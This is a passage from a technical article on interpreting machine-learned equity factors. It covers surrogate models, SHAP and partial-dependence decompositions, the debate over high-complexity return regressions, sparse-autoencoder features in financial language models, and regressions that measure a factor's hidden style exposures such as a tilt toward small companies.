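An $R^2$ of 0.9 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.95. But funds trade mostly on the extremes, and at that correlation only about 78% of the network's top tenth will be in the surrogate's top tenth if both sets of scores follow a normal distribution. With a correlation of 0.8, the overlap drops to about 56%. The overlap at both ends of the ranking therefore belongs in the report next to $R^2$, as do separate figures for small and thinly traded stocks, where a surrogate can do badly without much effect on the overall average.

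Next, the analyst should examine the residual, $y_i-g_i$. Suppose the network has an IC of 0.02 and the surrogate reproduces 90% of the variance of its scores. If the residual is uncorrelated with the surrogate and has an IC of 0.063, it accounts for all of the network's predictive power, and the surrogate explains only the part of the score that doesn't predict returns. Correlating the residual with later returns, and with size and volume, takes a few lines of code and would reveal this.

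A surrogate can closely match a network on existing stocks without using the same inputs. When size and volume are strongly correlated, a surrogate that uses only size can match a network that uses both. To check for this, the analyst can change the volume of several hundred stocks, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the two models' predictions change in the same way.

### Separating straight lines, curves and interactions

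*Beyond the Black Box* (Li, Turkington and Yazdani, 2020), by three State Street researchers, proposes another way to break down a model's predictions, using partial dependence curves. To draw a curve, a program sets one input to the same value for every observation, averages the model's predictions, and repeats this for other values. It then fits a straight line to the curve. The input's linear effect is the average distance between that line and the line's own mean, and its nonlinear effect is the average distance between the curve and the line. To measure the interaction between two inputs, the program varies both together and subtracts their separate effects. All three measures are in units of predicted return, so an analyst can compare a forest directly with a neural network.

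The method explains the surprising zero in the two-input tree. Relative to the average prediction of 0.5%, high momentum alone adds 0.5 percentage points and high volatility alone subtracts 1. Together, those effects would give a stock with both a prediction of 0%, but the tree predicts −1%, so the interaction is −1 point.

| Volatile winner | Momentum | Volatility | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
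| SHAP | 0 | −1.5 | (divided equally between the two) |
| State Street's split | +0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

SHAP splits the interaction equally between the two inputs, and momentum's half exactly cancels its separate effect. In the State Street version, the manager can see that high momentum is good by itself but bad when combined with high volatility, which is close to how a person would describe the tree.

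Li and colleagues tried the method on monthly returns of the ten major currencies, with data from 1990 to 2019 and five inputs. The relative linear effects were nearly the same in a random forest, a gradient boosting machine (which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors) and a neural network. In each, the largest interaction was between the difference in interest rates and a measure of market turbulence. All three models favored currencies with higher interest rates in calm markets, a strategy called the carry trade, and reversed it in turbulent ones. Agreement among such different models makes the pattern less likely to be a quirk of one algorithm, although all three learned from the same data.

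The researchers also divided the models' profits by forming portfolios from the linear part alone, then adding pairwise interactions, then the nonlinear effects of single inputs, and finally everything else. The order affects the results. The researchers added interactions before nonlinear effects because an interaction can turn a buy into a sell, while a nonlinear effect mostly changes the signal's strength. In 2002, during the training period, the pairwise interactions would have caused a large loss in all three models, but interactions among three or more inputs reversed it. A chart of single inputs and pairs would therefore have misrepresented what the models did that year.

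For stock selection the method has two drawbacks. It measures interactions pair by pair, and a model with 23 inputs has 253 pairs. Partial dependence also combines inputs from different observations, so the problem of size and volume remains. One model would have linear effects in the ratio of 2 to 0 and the other 1 to 1, although their portfolios would again be practically the same.

### A bet that comes from the training window

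SHAP and partial dependence both vary the inputs of a finished model, so neither will identify a bet that comes from how the model learned. The best-studied case concerns forecasts of the whole US stock market. Bryan Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou reported in 2024 that a regression with 12,000 predictors, trained on only 12 months of returns, could time the market profitably. In his slides, *The Virtue of Complexity*, Kelly, of Yale and AQR, advises analysts to use as many features as they can compute. Nagel (2025), in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction*, argues that their regression had learned nothing from its training data and was trading on momentum.

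Nagel begins by tracing the 12,000 predictors to 15 original ones, such as interest rates and the ratio of dividends to prices. Only one of the 15 is a past market return. A program multiplies the 15 by random numbers, adds them up, and takes the sine and cosine of the result. Repeating this 6,000 times gives the 12,000 predictors. With only 12 observations, countless regressions fit the training data perfectly, and the method selects the one with the smallest coefficients.

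If $z_t$ holds today's features, the rows of $Z$ hold the features for the 12 training months, and $r$ holds the returns that followed them, the forecast is

$$\hat r_{t+1} = w_t^\top r, \qquad w_t^\top = z_t^\top Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1}.$$

So the forecast is simply a weighted average of the last 12 monthly returns. The weights depend on $z_t^\top z_{t-k}$, which compares today's features with those of $k$ months ago. With thousands of random features, that product is very nearly

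$$\exp\!\left(-\tfrac{\gamma^2}{2}\,\lVert x_t-x_{t-k}\rVert^2\right),$$

where $x$ stands for the 15 original predictors and $\gamma$ is a constant, set to 2. It is close to 1 if the predictors have barely changed and close to 0 if they have changed a lot. The method thus looks for past months that resemble the present and averages the returns that followed them.

Weighting past returns by how similar the predictors were to today's would be sensible with many decades of data. Within a single year, however, today's values of slow-moving predictors such as the dividend-price ratio are nearly always closest to last month's. The latest returns therefore get the largest weights, and the forecast is high when the market has recently risen, which is momentum. When the predictors are volatile, even recent months look different from today, so all the weights shrink and the strategy takes smaller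 positions. The strategy behaves this way whatever the returns in the training data were.

Nagel then built such a strategy by hand. It weights the last 12 monthly returns by 12/78, 11/78 and so on down to 1/78, and divides the result by the recent variance of the predictors. After an adjustment for the market's return, this strategy had an information ratio of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the regression with 12,000 features. When Nagel also adjusted the regression's profits for the simple strategy, the unexplained return fell by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

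The most persuasive test uses artificial data. Nagel added a simulated component to the market's returns so that gains tended to be followed by losses. A method that learned from its training data should have picked up this pattern, or at least stopped betting on momentum. The important result is that the regression's momentum-like weights hardly changed. It also lost money, with an information ratio of −0.19, though the loss is only borderline significant ($t$-statistic of −1.8). In another test, Nagel randomly flipped the signs of the monthly surprises in the predictors, which destroys most of the information the predictors could contain but preserves how slowly and how unevenly they move. The information ratio barely fell, from 0.26 to 0.23.

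Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or findings. They distinguish nominal complexity, the number of features per observation, from effective complexity, and argue that more features help when the signal in the predictors has the right strength and structure. In a placebo test, they replaced the real predictors with artificial ones that moved as slowly but contained no information, and the profits disappeared. Nagel answers that the artificial predictors had constant volatility, so the test removed the volatility timing along with the information. A test that flips the signs instead avoids this problem, and in that test the profits remained.

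Nagel is more convincing on the 12-month case, because anyone who thinks the regression learned momentum from real data has to explain why it also found momentum in data built to reverse. The wider dispute is still open, and Nagel accepts that complex models can beat simple ones when there is enough data. In *Virtue or Mirage?*, the Federal Reserve economist Kılıç (2026) applied the same approach to eight exchange rates. The approach reliably beat the assumption of no predictable change for only three currencies with one set of predictors, and for only one currency with another set. Its best timing profits faded once the regression included an intercept, which suggests that the model had been picking up each currency's average drift.

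Nagel's main result is about timing the market and applies only partly to ranking stocks. When a similar method ranks stocks after training on 12 months of data, it gives much of the weight to a stock's own recent returns, because the closest match for a stock today is often the same stock a month or two ago. But a stock-ranking model has thousands of companies to learn from each month. Such a method earned more per unit of risk with 360 months of training data than with 12, which Nagel takes as a sign of real learning.

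A SHAP chart would have divided each market forecast among the 15 predictors, and an analyst might have used it to write a plausible story about dividends and interest rates. Nagel found the momentum bet by using algebra to work out what the training procedure does with its data. A manager can't do that for most networks, but the test with artificial data works on any model. The manager plants a known pattern in the training returns, retrains the model, and checks whether its scores change as they should.

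### Signals drawn from text

Funds also use language models to turn news, filings and earnings calls into scores. For these signals, dividing the prediction among the inputs means dividing it among words, which seldom explains much. Some researchers look inside the model instead. When a language model processes a headline, each layer produces a list of numbers, and a single number can play a role in many unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second, small network that rewrites this list $x$ as a longer list $h$ in which nearly every entry is zero:

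$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x+b), \qquad x' = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,h.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training keeps the reconstruction $x'$ close to $x$ and penalizes large values in $h$. Ideally, each entry of $h$ that remains nonzero, called a feature, then represents one recognizable concept. A language model labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most.

*Beyond the Black Box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2025), a paper by two quantitative analysts at Barclays, uses such features from Google's small Gemma-2B model to predict from news headlines whether a share price will rise or fall. The features are fed into a decision tree, so that a person can follow the path from headline to prediction. Financial terms, ticker symbols and place names were among the most important features. Tatsat and Shater find these intuitive, but a place name isn't itself a reason for a share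 to rise, and may only reveal which companies the headline is about. In that case, the tree's predictions could amount to a bet on a region or on companies of a certain kind. The feature labels only describe text, so the manager has to look at the stocks to find out whether this is happening.

In a second experiment, Tatsat and Shater strengthened a feature labeled as credit risk while the model sorted financial statements into five grades from very negative to very positive. The number of very positive statements that it classified correctly rose from 654 to 953, and the number of neutral statements that it mistook for somewhat positive fell from 132 to 36. This is stronger evidence than a label because it shows that the feature affects the model's output, but it doesn't show that the effect comes from the concept of credit risk. Showing that would require strengthening an unrelated feature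 by the same amount and finding a smaller effect.

*A Financial Brain Scan of the LLM* (2025) reports that trading on a larger set of 7,278 labeled features, rather than on the model's raw internal numbers, raised the Sharpe ratio (return above the interest on cash, divided by volatility). The increase was about 42% when the portfolio held equal amounts of each stock and 28% when it weighted stocks by market value. The strongest single predictors were macroeconomic and market-wide concepts. Equal weighting gives small companies far more influence, so the gap suggests that a good part of the improvement comes from small companies, which the labels alone would not indicate.

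The same technique works on models that don't use text. *When Price Charts Rhyme* (2026) examines a model that compares current stock charts with historical ones. The language model GPT-5.6 described 30 features related to returns and sorted them into 11 visual patterns. The researchers then raised or lowered individual features to see how the matching historical charts changed.

This work is still at an early stage in finance. *SAE-FiRE* (2025), which applies such features to earnings calls, noted that they had seen limited use in financial prediction. A manager who receives labeled features can give them the same blind test as descriptions of formulas, by asking a reader to guess from the label alone which new headlines activate the feature.

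### Using a readable model from the start

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that for important decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and build models they can understand directly. An explanation can't match the original model completely, because then it could replace the model. Where the two differ, the explanation is wrong, often without warning. Rudin also disputes the common belief that understandable models predict worse. Many different models usually fit a dataset about equally well, and at least one of them is likely to be simple, especially when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table.

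MSCI's case fits this description well, since its inputs are named style exposures. A readable alternative would be a model that adds up one curve for each of the forest's four inputs and one surface for each of their six pairs. Ten charts would show everything the model does, so nobody would need SHAP to explain it. It would have to be tested to see whether it predicts as well as the forest, but there is some reason for optimism. *Algometrics* (2026) cites research in which tree-based methods matched the gains of deep networks and were easier to interpret.

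Defenders of after-the-fact explanations can point to the same case. Even MSCI's forest, which is far more flexible than ten charts, had an information ratio of 0.9 over the last five years, compared with 1.4 for the networks. Few funds would give up a third of their risk-adjusted return for readability. A wrong trade also does less harm than a wrong prison sentence or medical diagnosis, the kind of decision that worries Rudin most, and the errors in a fund's thousands of small trades partly cancel. For text, no readable model has comparable ability. An imperfect explanation can still be useful. For example, a rough SHAP chart may be enough to reveal that a factor depends heavily on a field that is often missing.

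A reasonable policy is to fit a readable model to the same data as the network, and to accept the network only if it still performs better on new data after trading costs. If the fund does choose the network, the readable model remains useful as a benchmark for deciding which stocks a person should examine first, namely those on which the two models disagree most.

But Rudin's argument is about understanding how a model reaches its scores. A readable model can still carry a bet that nobody chose, as the average-daily-range rule does. To find that bet, the manager has to run the same regressions as for a neural network.

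## Measuring style exposures with regressions

A regression splits a set of numbers into a part explained by other numbers and a remainder. Managers use two kinds to measure a learned factor's style exposures, and neither requires any knowledge of the model. A score regression relates the scores of many stocks on one date to those stocks' characteristics. A return regression relates the daily returns of the portfolio built on the factor to the returns of known styles over many days.

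### The score regression

On each date $t$, the manager estimates

$$s_{i,t} = a_t + \sum_k b_{k,t}\,X_{ik,t} + e_{i,t},$$

where $s_{i,t}$ is the score of stock $i$, $X_{ik,t}$ is its value on characteristic $k$ (size, say, or momentum), and $e_{i,t}$ is the residual. The manager first rescales the scores and each characteristic to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across stocks. The coefficient $b_k$ is then the number of standard deviations by which the score changes when characteristic $k$ rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. $R^2$ is the share of the variance in scores that the characteristics account for. The residual is the score after neutralization, and its correlation with later returns is the residual IC. A residual IC near zero means that the factor predicted little or nothing beyond the listed styles.

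A single date with 500 stocks is enough for a usable estimate, so the manager can run this test before the fund trades. It would reveal the average-daily-range rule's bet on small companies on the day the rule arrived. But the test finds only exposures to characteristics on the manager's list. It also measures the exposures of the scores, and an optimizer or a position limit can change those of the final portfolio. The manager should therefore also compute $\sum_i w_i X_{ik}$, the exposure of the actual holdings with weights $w_i$, which requires no regression.

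Clipping extreme values of the score but not of the styles can distort the residual IC. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Compact Selective State-Space Model for Cross-Sectional Stock Return Ranking*, measured the exposures of seven neural networks to eight styles, using about 1,000 mid-sized Chinese companies. They tested their procedure on a score equal to the last five days' return with its sign reversed. The five-day return was one of the eight styles, so the residual IC should have been zero. When they clipped the score but not the style, it was 0.0152, more than twice the raw IC of 0.0065. After they clipped both in the same way, it was −0.0009.

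### When two characteristics overlap

Suppose a factor's scores have a correlation of −0.45 with size and −0.30 with dollar volume, and that size and dollar volume have a correlation of 0.9 with each other. Taken one at a time, these correlations describe a factor that favors small, thinly traded companies. With both characteristics in one regression, the coefficients are

$$b_{\text{size}} = \frac{-0.45 - (-0.30)(0.9)}{1-0.9^2} \approx -0.95, \qquad b_{\text{vol}} = \frac{-0.30-(-0.45)(0.9)}{1-0.9^2} \approx +0.55,$$

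and the sign on volume has flipped. $R^2$ is $(-0.95)(-0.45) + (0.55)(-0.30) \approx 0.26$.

The sign flips because the joint coefficient on volume measures how the factor varies with volume among stocks of the same size. Small companies trade less, so a factor related to volume only through size would have a correlation of −0.45 × 0.9, or about −0.41, with volume. The actual correlation is only −0.30, so among companies of equal size, the factor must be higher for those that trade more. Its top stocks trade less than the average stock but more than other companies of their size.

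The simple correlation is the right number for judging how hard the positions will be to sell. If scores and characteristics follow a normal distribution, the top tenth of stocks by score will average 0.53 standard deviations below the market in dollar volume. A manager who took the joint coefficient of +0.55 on volume to mean that the factor picks liquid stocks would be badly wrong. The joint coefficients are more useful, though, for understanding what kind of stock the factor picks. With $z$ for size and $v$ for volume, $-0.95z + 0.55v$ is the same as $-0.40z + 0.55(v-z)$, and $v-z$ is roughly turnover, the amount of trading relative to the company's size. So the factor leans toward small companies and stocks with high turnover.

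Jacobs and Levy introduced this way of separating characteristics more than three decades ago and return to it in *Factor Modeling* (2021). Their method, which they call disentangling, estimates the relationships between returns and many company characteristics together. Doing so makes each estimate less precise. With 500 stocks, the standard error of the size coefficient is about 0.04 when size is alone in the regression and 0.09 when volume is added. With 100 stocks and both characteristics, it would be about 0.20.

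Now suppose the factor's raw IC is 0.030, and that size and dollar volume have ICs of −0.04 and −0.03, so small and thinly traded stocks did better. The residual IC is

$$\frac{0.030 - (-0.95)(-0.04) - (0.55)(-0.03)}{\sqrt{1-0.26}} \approx 0.010.$$

About two-thirds of the predictive power has gone. The result depends on which controls the manager included.

| Controls | Coefficient on size | Coefficient on volume | $R^2$ | Residual IC |
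|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dollar volume only | | −0.30 | 0.09 | 0.022 |
| Size only | −0.45 | | 0.20 | 0.013 |
| Both | −0.95 | +0.55 | 0.26 | 0.010 |

$R^2$ is the number to report for a factor's exposure to styles, and the residual IC is the one to report for its prediction. The ratio of residual to raw IC, here one-third, doesn't work as a measure of exposure because it also depends on how the styles happened to perform. If size and volume had both had an IC of zero in this period, the residual IC would have been 0.035, higher than the raw IC, with exactly the same exposures. Chen and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial scores, holding the real predictive content constant while gradually increasing the exposure to one style. The ratio rose from 0.82 to 1.11 when the style was the last five days' return and fell as low as 0.73 when the style was low volatility. $R^2$ rose steadily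 in both cases, from 0.01 to about 0.35.

Across the seven networks, $R^2$ ranged from 0.16 to 0.22. Removing the styles lowered the best network's average rank IC from 0.089 to 0.073, but it also lowered the day-to-day standard deviation of the IC by a third. Most of the predicted return came overnight, before anyone could have traded on the score. The researchers had no data on market value, so they used average trading value to measure size. This is the "dollar volume only" row of the table, so a bet on small companies could remain in the residual.

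### The return regression

The return regression uses the history of the portfolio:

$$R_t = \alpha + \sum_k \beta_k F_{k,t} + u_t.$$

Here $R_t$ is the portfolio's return on day $t$, and $F_{k,t}$ is the return of style $k$, for example the return of small companies minus that of large ones. The loading $\beta_k$ measures how strongly the portfolio moves with style $k$, and $\alpha$ is the average return that the styles do not explain.

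There are two ways to construct the style returns. The economists Eugene Fama and Kenneth French sort stocks into groups by a characteristic and subtract the return of one group from another. skfolio's *Factor Models*, a guide to a portfolio software library, points out that such portfolios are not pure bets on one style. A small-minus-large portfolio, for instance, will also be long thinly traded stocks and short heavily traded ones. The other way, used in commercial risk models, is to regress the returns of all stocks on their characteristics each day. Dixon and Polson (2020), in *Deep Fundamental Factor Models*, write this as $r_t = B_t f_t + \epsilon_t$, where the matrix $B_t$ holds the known characteristics and the regression estimates the style returns $f_t$. Each style return is the return to one characteristic with the others held fixed. Fama and French (2020), in *Comparing Cross-Section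 and Time-Series Factor Models*, found that factors built this way described average stock returns better than their own sorted portfolios did. That is a reason to prefer regression-based factors when the data are available, although the study tested how well factors explain average returns, not how well they detect the bets in a portfolio.

The factor returns also need to cover the same days as the portfolio's returns. A mismatch of one day would push most loadings toward zero and make a portfolio look more independent of the styles than it is. *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), which describes a reinforcement-learning system for market-neutral portfolios, regresses the system's returns on the market, size, value, profitability, momentum and short-term reversal. For British, German, Chinese and Hong Kong stocks, the researchers found no equivalent public series and built the first four factors from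 the local index's members. Where a factor's data came out after the local market had closed, they moved its returns by a day.

An investor who sees only a fund's returns can run this regression but not the score regression. It also covers the portfolio as the fund actually traded it, and it can include anything with a return series, such as oil or government bonds. But it needs a long window to give a precise estimate, so it is slow to show changes. If the portfolio's unexplained daily volatility is 0.6% and the size style's volatility is 0.5%, the standard error of the size loading is about 0.15 after 60 trading days and 0.08 after 250. If the loading switched from +0.5 to −0.5 five weeks ago, a regression on the last 250 days would still show about +0.4, while the score regression would show the change on the day it happened.

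*Alpha-R1* (2025), which describes a language model trained to choose among existing factors, has examples of both good and bad ways to read such loadings. The researchers regressed the returns of the resulting portfolios on the difference between a small-company index and a large-company index.

| Stocks | Size loading | $R^2$ | Unexplained return per year | $t$-statistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
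| CSI 300 (large Chinese companies) | 0.33 | 4% | 20.2% | 2.09 |
| S&P 500 (large US companies) | −0.03 | 0% | 22.6% | 2.04 |
| CSI 1000 (smaller Chinese companies) | 1.10 | 27% | 39.8% | 2.70 |
| Russell 2000 (small US companies) | 1.06 | 14% | 42.2% | 2.46 |

Even a random portfolio of Russell 2000 stocks would move with small companies, unless the researchers had first subtracted the index's return. Loadings above 1 are therefore not enough to show that the factor itself heavily favors small companies. The regression can't separate the stock universe's tilt toward small companies from the factor's tilt within that universe, but a score regression within the Russell 2000 would. The unexplained returns in the last columns have only one style removed, so they may still contain momentum, volatility or anything else.

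### When the two regressions disagree

A company can have the characteristics of one style and the price movements of another. *Cross sectional asset pricing with individual stocks betas versus characteristics* found correlations below 0.5 between companies' characteristics and their loadings on the matching styles, even after correcting for estimation error. One company in the paper was cheap enough to count as a value stock but had a negative loading on the value style, as a growth company would. A factor that picks many such companies will look like a value factor in a score regression and a growth factor in a return regression. Both results are correct, because the characteristics describe what the fund owns, while the loadings indicate what its profits are likely to move with.

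Most disagreements between the two tests have more ordinary causes, which the manager should rule out first. The return regression may still reflect old positions, which the manager can check by running both tests over the same recent months. Or the optimizer may have given the portfolio different style exposures from the scores, in which case the exposures of the holdings will agree with the regression loadings and not with the scores.

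*AlphaLedger* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) applied both kinds of test to a learned portfolio. It trained a small language model to write candidate factors for Chinese stocks, regressed each candidate's past returns on six style returns, and kept the candidates whose returns were still strong once the style component was subtracted. The final portfolio held 40 stocks in equal amounts from January 2025 to July 2026. Its holdings nevertheless had an average size exposure of −1.58 standard deviations, by far the largest of the five exposures measured. Only 3 of the 40 factors came from prompts that mentioned company size.

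The screen worked, but it checked only that a candidate earned something besides style returns, and a factor that leans heavily toward small companies can easily do that. The size exposure of −1.58 also overstates the factors' own lean. Li and colleagues measured size relative to the market average weighted by market value, which giant companies dominate. If the logarithm of market value is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, this average is one standard deviation above the average company. Forty stocks picked at random and held in equal amounts would then have an exposure of about −1. To find out how much the factor itself contributes, a manager should compare its exposure with that of an equal-weighted portfolio of the same universe.

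In a breakdown of the portfolio's profits, size accounted for 12 percentage points of gain, and 70.5 points were unexplained. Removing the size exposure reduced the gain by much more than 12 points. When Li and colleagues forced the portfolio's size exposure to match the market's, $1 grew to $1.49 instead of $1.95. When they matched all five styles, it grew to $1.39. Much of the reduction presumably comes from replacing stocks that the model ranked highly, because most of those were small. So the unexplained profit also came mainly from small companies, though it isn't included in the 12 points attributed to size.

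### Exposures across nine search methods

Wang and Ventre's FactorBench is the broadest published application of the score regression to machine-found factors. It compares nine search methods in five markets: the S&P 100, the Hang Seng Index, 272 members of China's CSI 300, the FTSE 100 and the Nikkei 225. Wang and Ventre ran each method three times in each market, which produced 4,914 factors. All the methods used daily prices and volumes to predict returns over the next 20 trading days. They searched data from 2017 to 2021 and could use data from 2022 and 2023 to choose among candidates. The test period ran from January 2024 to October 2025.

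The regression had five controls:

- market beta (how strongly a stock moves with the market), over 252 trading days
- volatility, over 60 days
- momentum, the return from 252 to 21 days ago
- short-term reversal, the last 21 days' return with its sign changed
- liquidity, the logarithm of average dollar volume over 20 days

Wang and Ventre measured exposure with adjusted $R^2$, which corrects for the fact that even irrelevant controls fit some of the scores by luck:

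$$\bar R^2 = 1-(1-R^2)\,\frac{n-1}{n-p-1},$$

with $n$ stocks and $p$ controls. The correction matters in small markets. With 100 stocks and five controls that have nothing to do with the scores, the ordinary $R^2$ would average about 0.05.

Genetic programming and R&D-Agent had the highest adjusted $R^2$. The ranking of the methods hardly changed between the training, validation and test periods, so a method's exposures seem to be a lasting property of the signals it produces. Wang and Ventre suggest that genetic programming easily rediscovers the controls because it recombines the same price and volume data from which they are built, and that R&D-Agent's language model may tend to produce well-known financial ideas.

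They then combined each method's factors into one composite signal and measured it in the test period. The last two columns give the yearly return of a long-short portfolio after trading costs.

| Method | Type | Raw IC | Residual IC | Return, raw | Return, neutralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha101 | Published formulas | 0.0238 | 0.0237 | 2.6% | 3.0% |
| Genetic programming | Genetic | 0.0165 | −0.0067 | 3.7% | −2.0% |
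| AlphaGen | Reinforcement learning | 0.0064 | −0.0080 | 2.3% | −2.4% |
| AlphaQCM | Reinforcement learning | 0.0191 | 0.0175 | 3.7% | 1.3% |
| AlphaCFG | Guided search | 0.0111 | 0.0007 | 1.0% | −1.4% |
| AlphaForge | Generative | 0.0138 | −0.0019 | 2.9% | −0.8% |
| AlphaSAGE | Generative | 0.0107 | −0.0025 | 2.9% | −0.9% |
| R&D-Agent | Language model | 0.0253 | 0.0011 | 6.5% | −1.6% |
| AlphaAgent | Language model | 0.0030 | −0.0025 | 0.3% | −2.2% |
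| QuantaAlpha | Language model | 0.0153 | 0.0029 | 2.7% | −0.4% |

R&D-Agent had the highest raw IC and return, but neutralization left almost nothing of either. Its return fell from 6.5% to −1.6%. The neutralized portfolio traded more, but at the benchmark's cost of 0.1% per dollar traded, the extra trading explains only about 0.2 percentage points of that fall. AlphaQCM was the only automated method that still made money. Alpha101, a library of human-written formulas published in 2016, lost almost nothing to neutralization.

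The drops from raw to residual IC show reasonably well where the predictive power came from in those 22 months, but the ranking of the residual ICs is much less certain. The daily ICs vary by roughly 0.1 to 0.2, and the test period contains only about 22 non-overlapping 20-day periods. Even if the five markets were independent, the standard error of each average would be about 0.01 to 0.02, so AlphaQCM's 0.0175 is not clearly above zero, let alone above R&D-Agent's 0.0011.

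Wang and Ventre also measured how similar the factors in each pool were, using the typical correlation between two factors' stock rankings, ignoring sign. AlphaGen and AlphaQCM had the most repetitive pools. Depending on the market, the median correlation between two factors from the same run was 0.33 to 0.67 for AlphaQCM and 0.02 to 0.22 for R&D-Agent. AlphaGen's factors also resembled AlphaQCM's, with a median correlation of 0.46, as expected given the systems' related formula languages and goals. The language-model pools were closer to Alpha101 than most of the others. A typical R&D-Agent factor was about as similar to an Alpha101 formula as two Alpha101 formulas are to each other, with a correlation of about 0.09 in both cases.

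The pool with the most similar factors therefore kept the most predictive power, while one of the most varied pools lost nearly all of its predictive power. Low correlation between factors doesn't protect a fund against a shared style bet. If twenty factors each lean slightly toward volatile stocks and are otherwise unrelated, averaging them cancels most of the unrelated parts but none of the lean.

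FactorBench doesn't control for size or industry. In the worked example, leaving out size more than doubled the residual IC, from 0.010 to 0.022. The benchmark's five markets consist of large companies, so it can't reveal a small-cap tilt, and a low $R^2$ in it isn't evidence that a factor has none. It also uses fixed lists of companies for the whole period, which leaves out many that shrank or failed.

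*CrossAlpha* (2026), a benchmark based on annual reports, includes the two missing controls. It subtracts each sector's average score, regresses the result on the logarithm of market value, and keeps the residual. The paper describes this residual as unrelated to sector and size, but the second step can reintroduce differences between sectors. If the size coefficient is −0.4 and a sector's companies are on average one standard deviation larger than the market, that sector's average score becomes +0.4. Regressing the scores on size and sector together avoids this problem.

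*Report2Alpha-Bench* (Zhang, Yang and Meng, 2026) applied a much stricter test to newer models. Four language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, developed factors from Chinese brokerage reports, using minute-by-minute and order-book data as well as daily prices. The researchers first neutralized the factor scores against six styles, including size. They then measured profits using only the part of each stock's return that the market, 32 industries and ten styles did not explain. They wanted to avoid rewarding lucky style bets, because small and large Chinese companies took turns leading the market in 2024 and recent winners did well in 2025.

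Even so, in 19 of 28 research runs, the resulting factor pool had a Sharpe ratio of at least 2 in 2024 and 2025, before trading costs. The models' training data may have included information about those years, which would inflate the results. Still, automated search evidently doesn't have to produce factors that overlap heavily with known styles. The methods in FactorBench could use only daily prices and volumes of large companies, and few predictive patterns in such data are new.

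### Curved, conditional and changing exposures

The regressions above fit straight lines, so they can miss a strong exposure that isn't linear. Suppose a factor's scores are proportional to the square of standardized size, so that the smallest and largest companies score high and those in between score low. If sizes are normally distributed, the scores have zero correlation with size, and $R^2$ is also zero. The manager can find the pattern by sorting the stocks into ten groups by size and averaging the scores in each. The average would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the mean in the smallest and largest groups, and 0.7 below it in the two middle groups.

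Such curves exist in real markets. Ciliberti, Sérié and colleagues (2017), in *The "Size Premium" in Equity Markets*, found that very small and very large companies have betas below 1 and medium-sized companies have betas above 1. This happens because beta depends on the product of a stock's volatility, which falls with size, and its correlation with the market, which rises. A fund that avoids both extremes of size can therefore be neutral on size in a linear test and still lose more than expected when the market falls. When they sorted stocks by dollar volume instead, beta rose steadily with volume. *A Cap-Axis Integral Diagnostic of Factor Models* (2026) measured the pattern that each factor in a set left across the whole range of company sizes. The factors' ordinary size loadings explained only about 2% of the differences in how large those patterns were.

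Another remedy is to add powers of a characteristic to the regression. Chen and colleagues included the cube of size among their eight styles. The cube captures a curve that steepens at both ends, but the manager needs the square to capture the symmetric curve above. It makes sense to sort into groups first, because sorting requires no guess about the shape.

An exposure can also depend on a second characteristic. A factor might buy recent winners among small companies and recent losers among large ones. If size and momentum are unrelated, its correlation with each of them is close to zero. The manager can find the pattern with a three-by-three table that groups stocks by size and then by momentum, or by adding the product of the two characteristics to the regression as an interaction term:

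$$s_i = a + b_1 X_{i1} + b_2 X_{i2} + b_{12}\,X_{i1}X_{i2} + e_i.$$

Ten styles have 45 pairwise products, and about two of them would look significant at the 5% level by chance. A product deserves attention if its coefficient is large on many dates or if somebody had a reason to suspect it beforehand.

When there are too many products to examine, software can select them. Dixon and Polson compared two ways of doing this for stocks in the Russell 1000 index, using 49 inputs. One was a regression that included squares and pairwise products of the inputs and shrank weak coefficients to zero. The other was a neural network, whose first derivatives give the slope for each input and whose second derivatives give the interactions. The best-performing network used ReLU units, which are made of straight segments and have no useful second derivatives, so they needed a smoother network for the interpretation.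 They predicted returns, but a manager can use the same tools to predict the factor's scores.

Exposures also change over time, and an average may not show this. If a factor's size coefficient is +0.5 on half the dates and −0.5 on the rest, the average is zero, although size accounts for 25% of the variance in scores on every date. Plotting the coefficient by date is the simplest way to detect such changes. AlphaLedger's average size exposure of −1.58 includes a period around June and July 2026 when the portfolio moved close to the market average before returning to small companies. The shift coincided with a temporary increase in the weight the system gave to factors based on large orders.

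For the return regression, the usual remedy is a rolling window, which repeats the estimate each day on only the most recent returns. A 60-day window picks up a change much sooner than a 250-day window but has twice the standard error. If the manager suspects that the exposure depends on market conditions, it is better to model that directly:

$$R_t = \alpha + \sum_k (\beta_k + \delta_k D_{t-1})F_{k,t} + u_t,$$

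where $D_{t-1}$ is 1 if the market was volatile up to the previous day and 0 otherwise, and $\delta_k$ is the change in the loading. AlphaLedger sets its factor weights according to four market states (rising or falling, calm or volatile), so its exposures are likely to differ between them, and those states are the natural way to split its history.

Such splits leave few independent observations. Chen and colleagues reported separate results for 55 days of market stress in 2024, but those days fell into only four episodes. They also identified the episodes using data from the whole year. That is acceptable for describing the past, but a fund could not have known at the time which days would qualify.

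### When the exposure is the intended source of return

Some funds want to own small or thinly traded companies, which they expect to do better. Ciliberti and colleagues, of the Paris investment firm Capital Fund Management, argue that the size effect is real but that market value is a poor way to capture it. They simulated portfolios around the world from 1950 on and removed the portfolios' exposure to the overall market. Buying small companies against large ones then had a $t$-statistic of only 0.9, while buying thinly traded stocks against heavily traded ones reached 3.2. After they also removed a lean toward volatile stocks, the figures were 5.0 and 5.1. The main advantage of using dollar volume is therefore that a fund can skip the adjustment for volatility. The researchers could not determine why the effect exists. Very large weekly losses are more common in small stocks, but a diversified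 fund can mostly avoid that risk.

For a fund that shares this view, neutralizing the exposure would remove return that it expects to earn. The learned factor should still have to beat the simple version of the same bet. In the worked example, ranking stocks by smallness alone would have had an IC of 0.040, against 0.030 for the factor. The best mix of size and volume would have reached 0.0423. Because the residual is unrelated to both, the squares of the ICs add up, and including the factor would raise the total to

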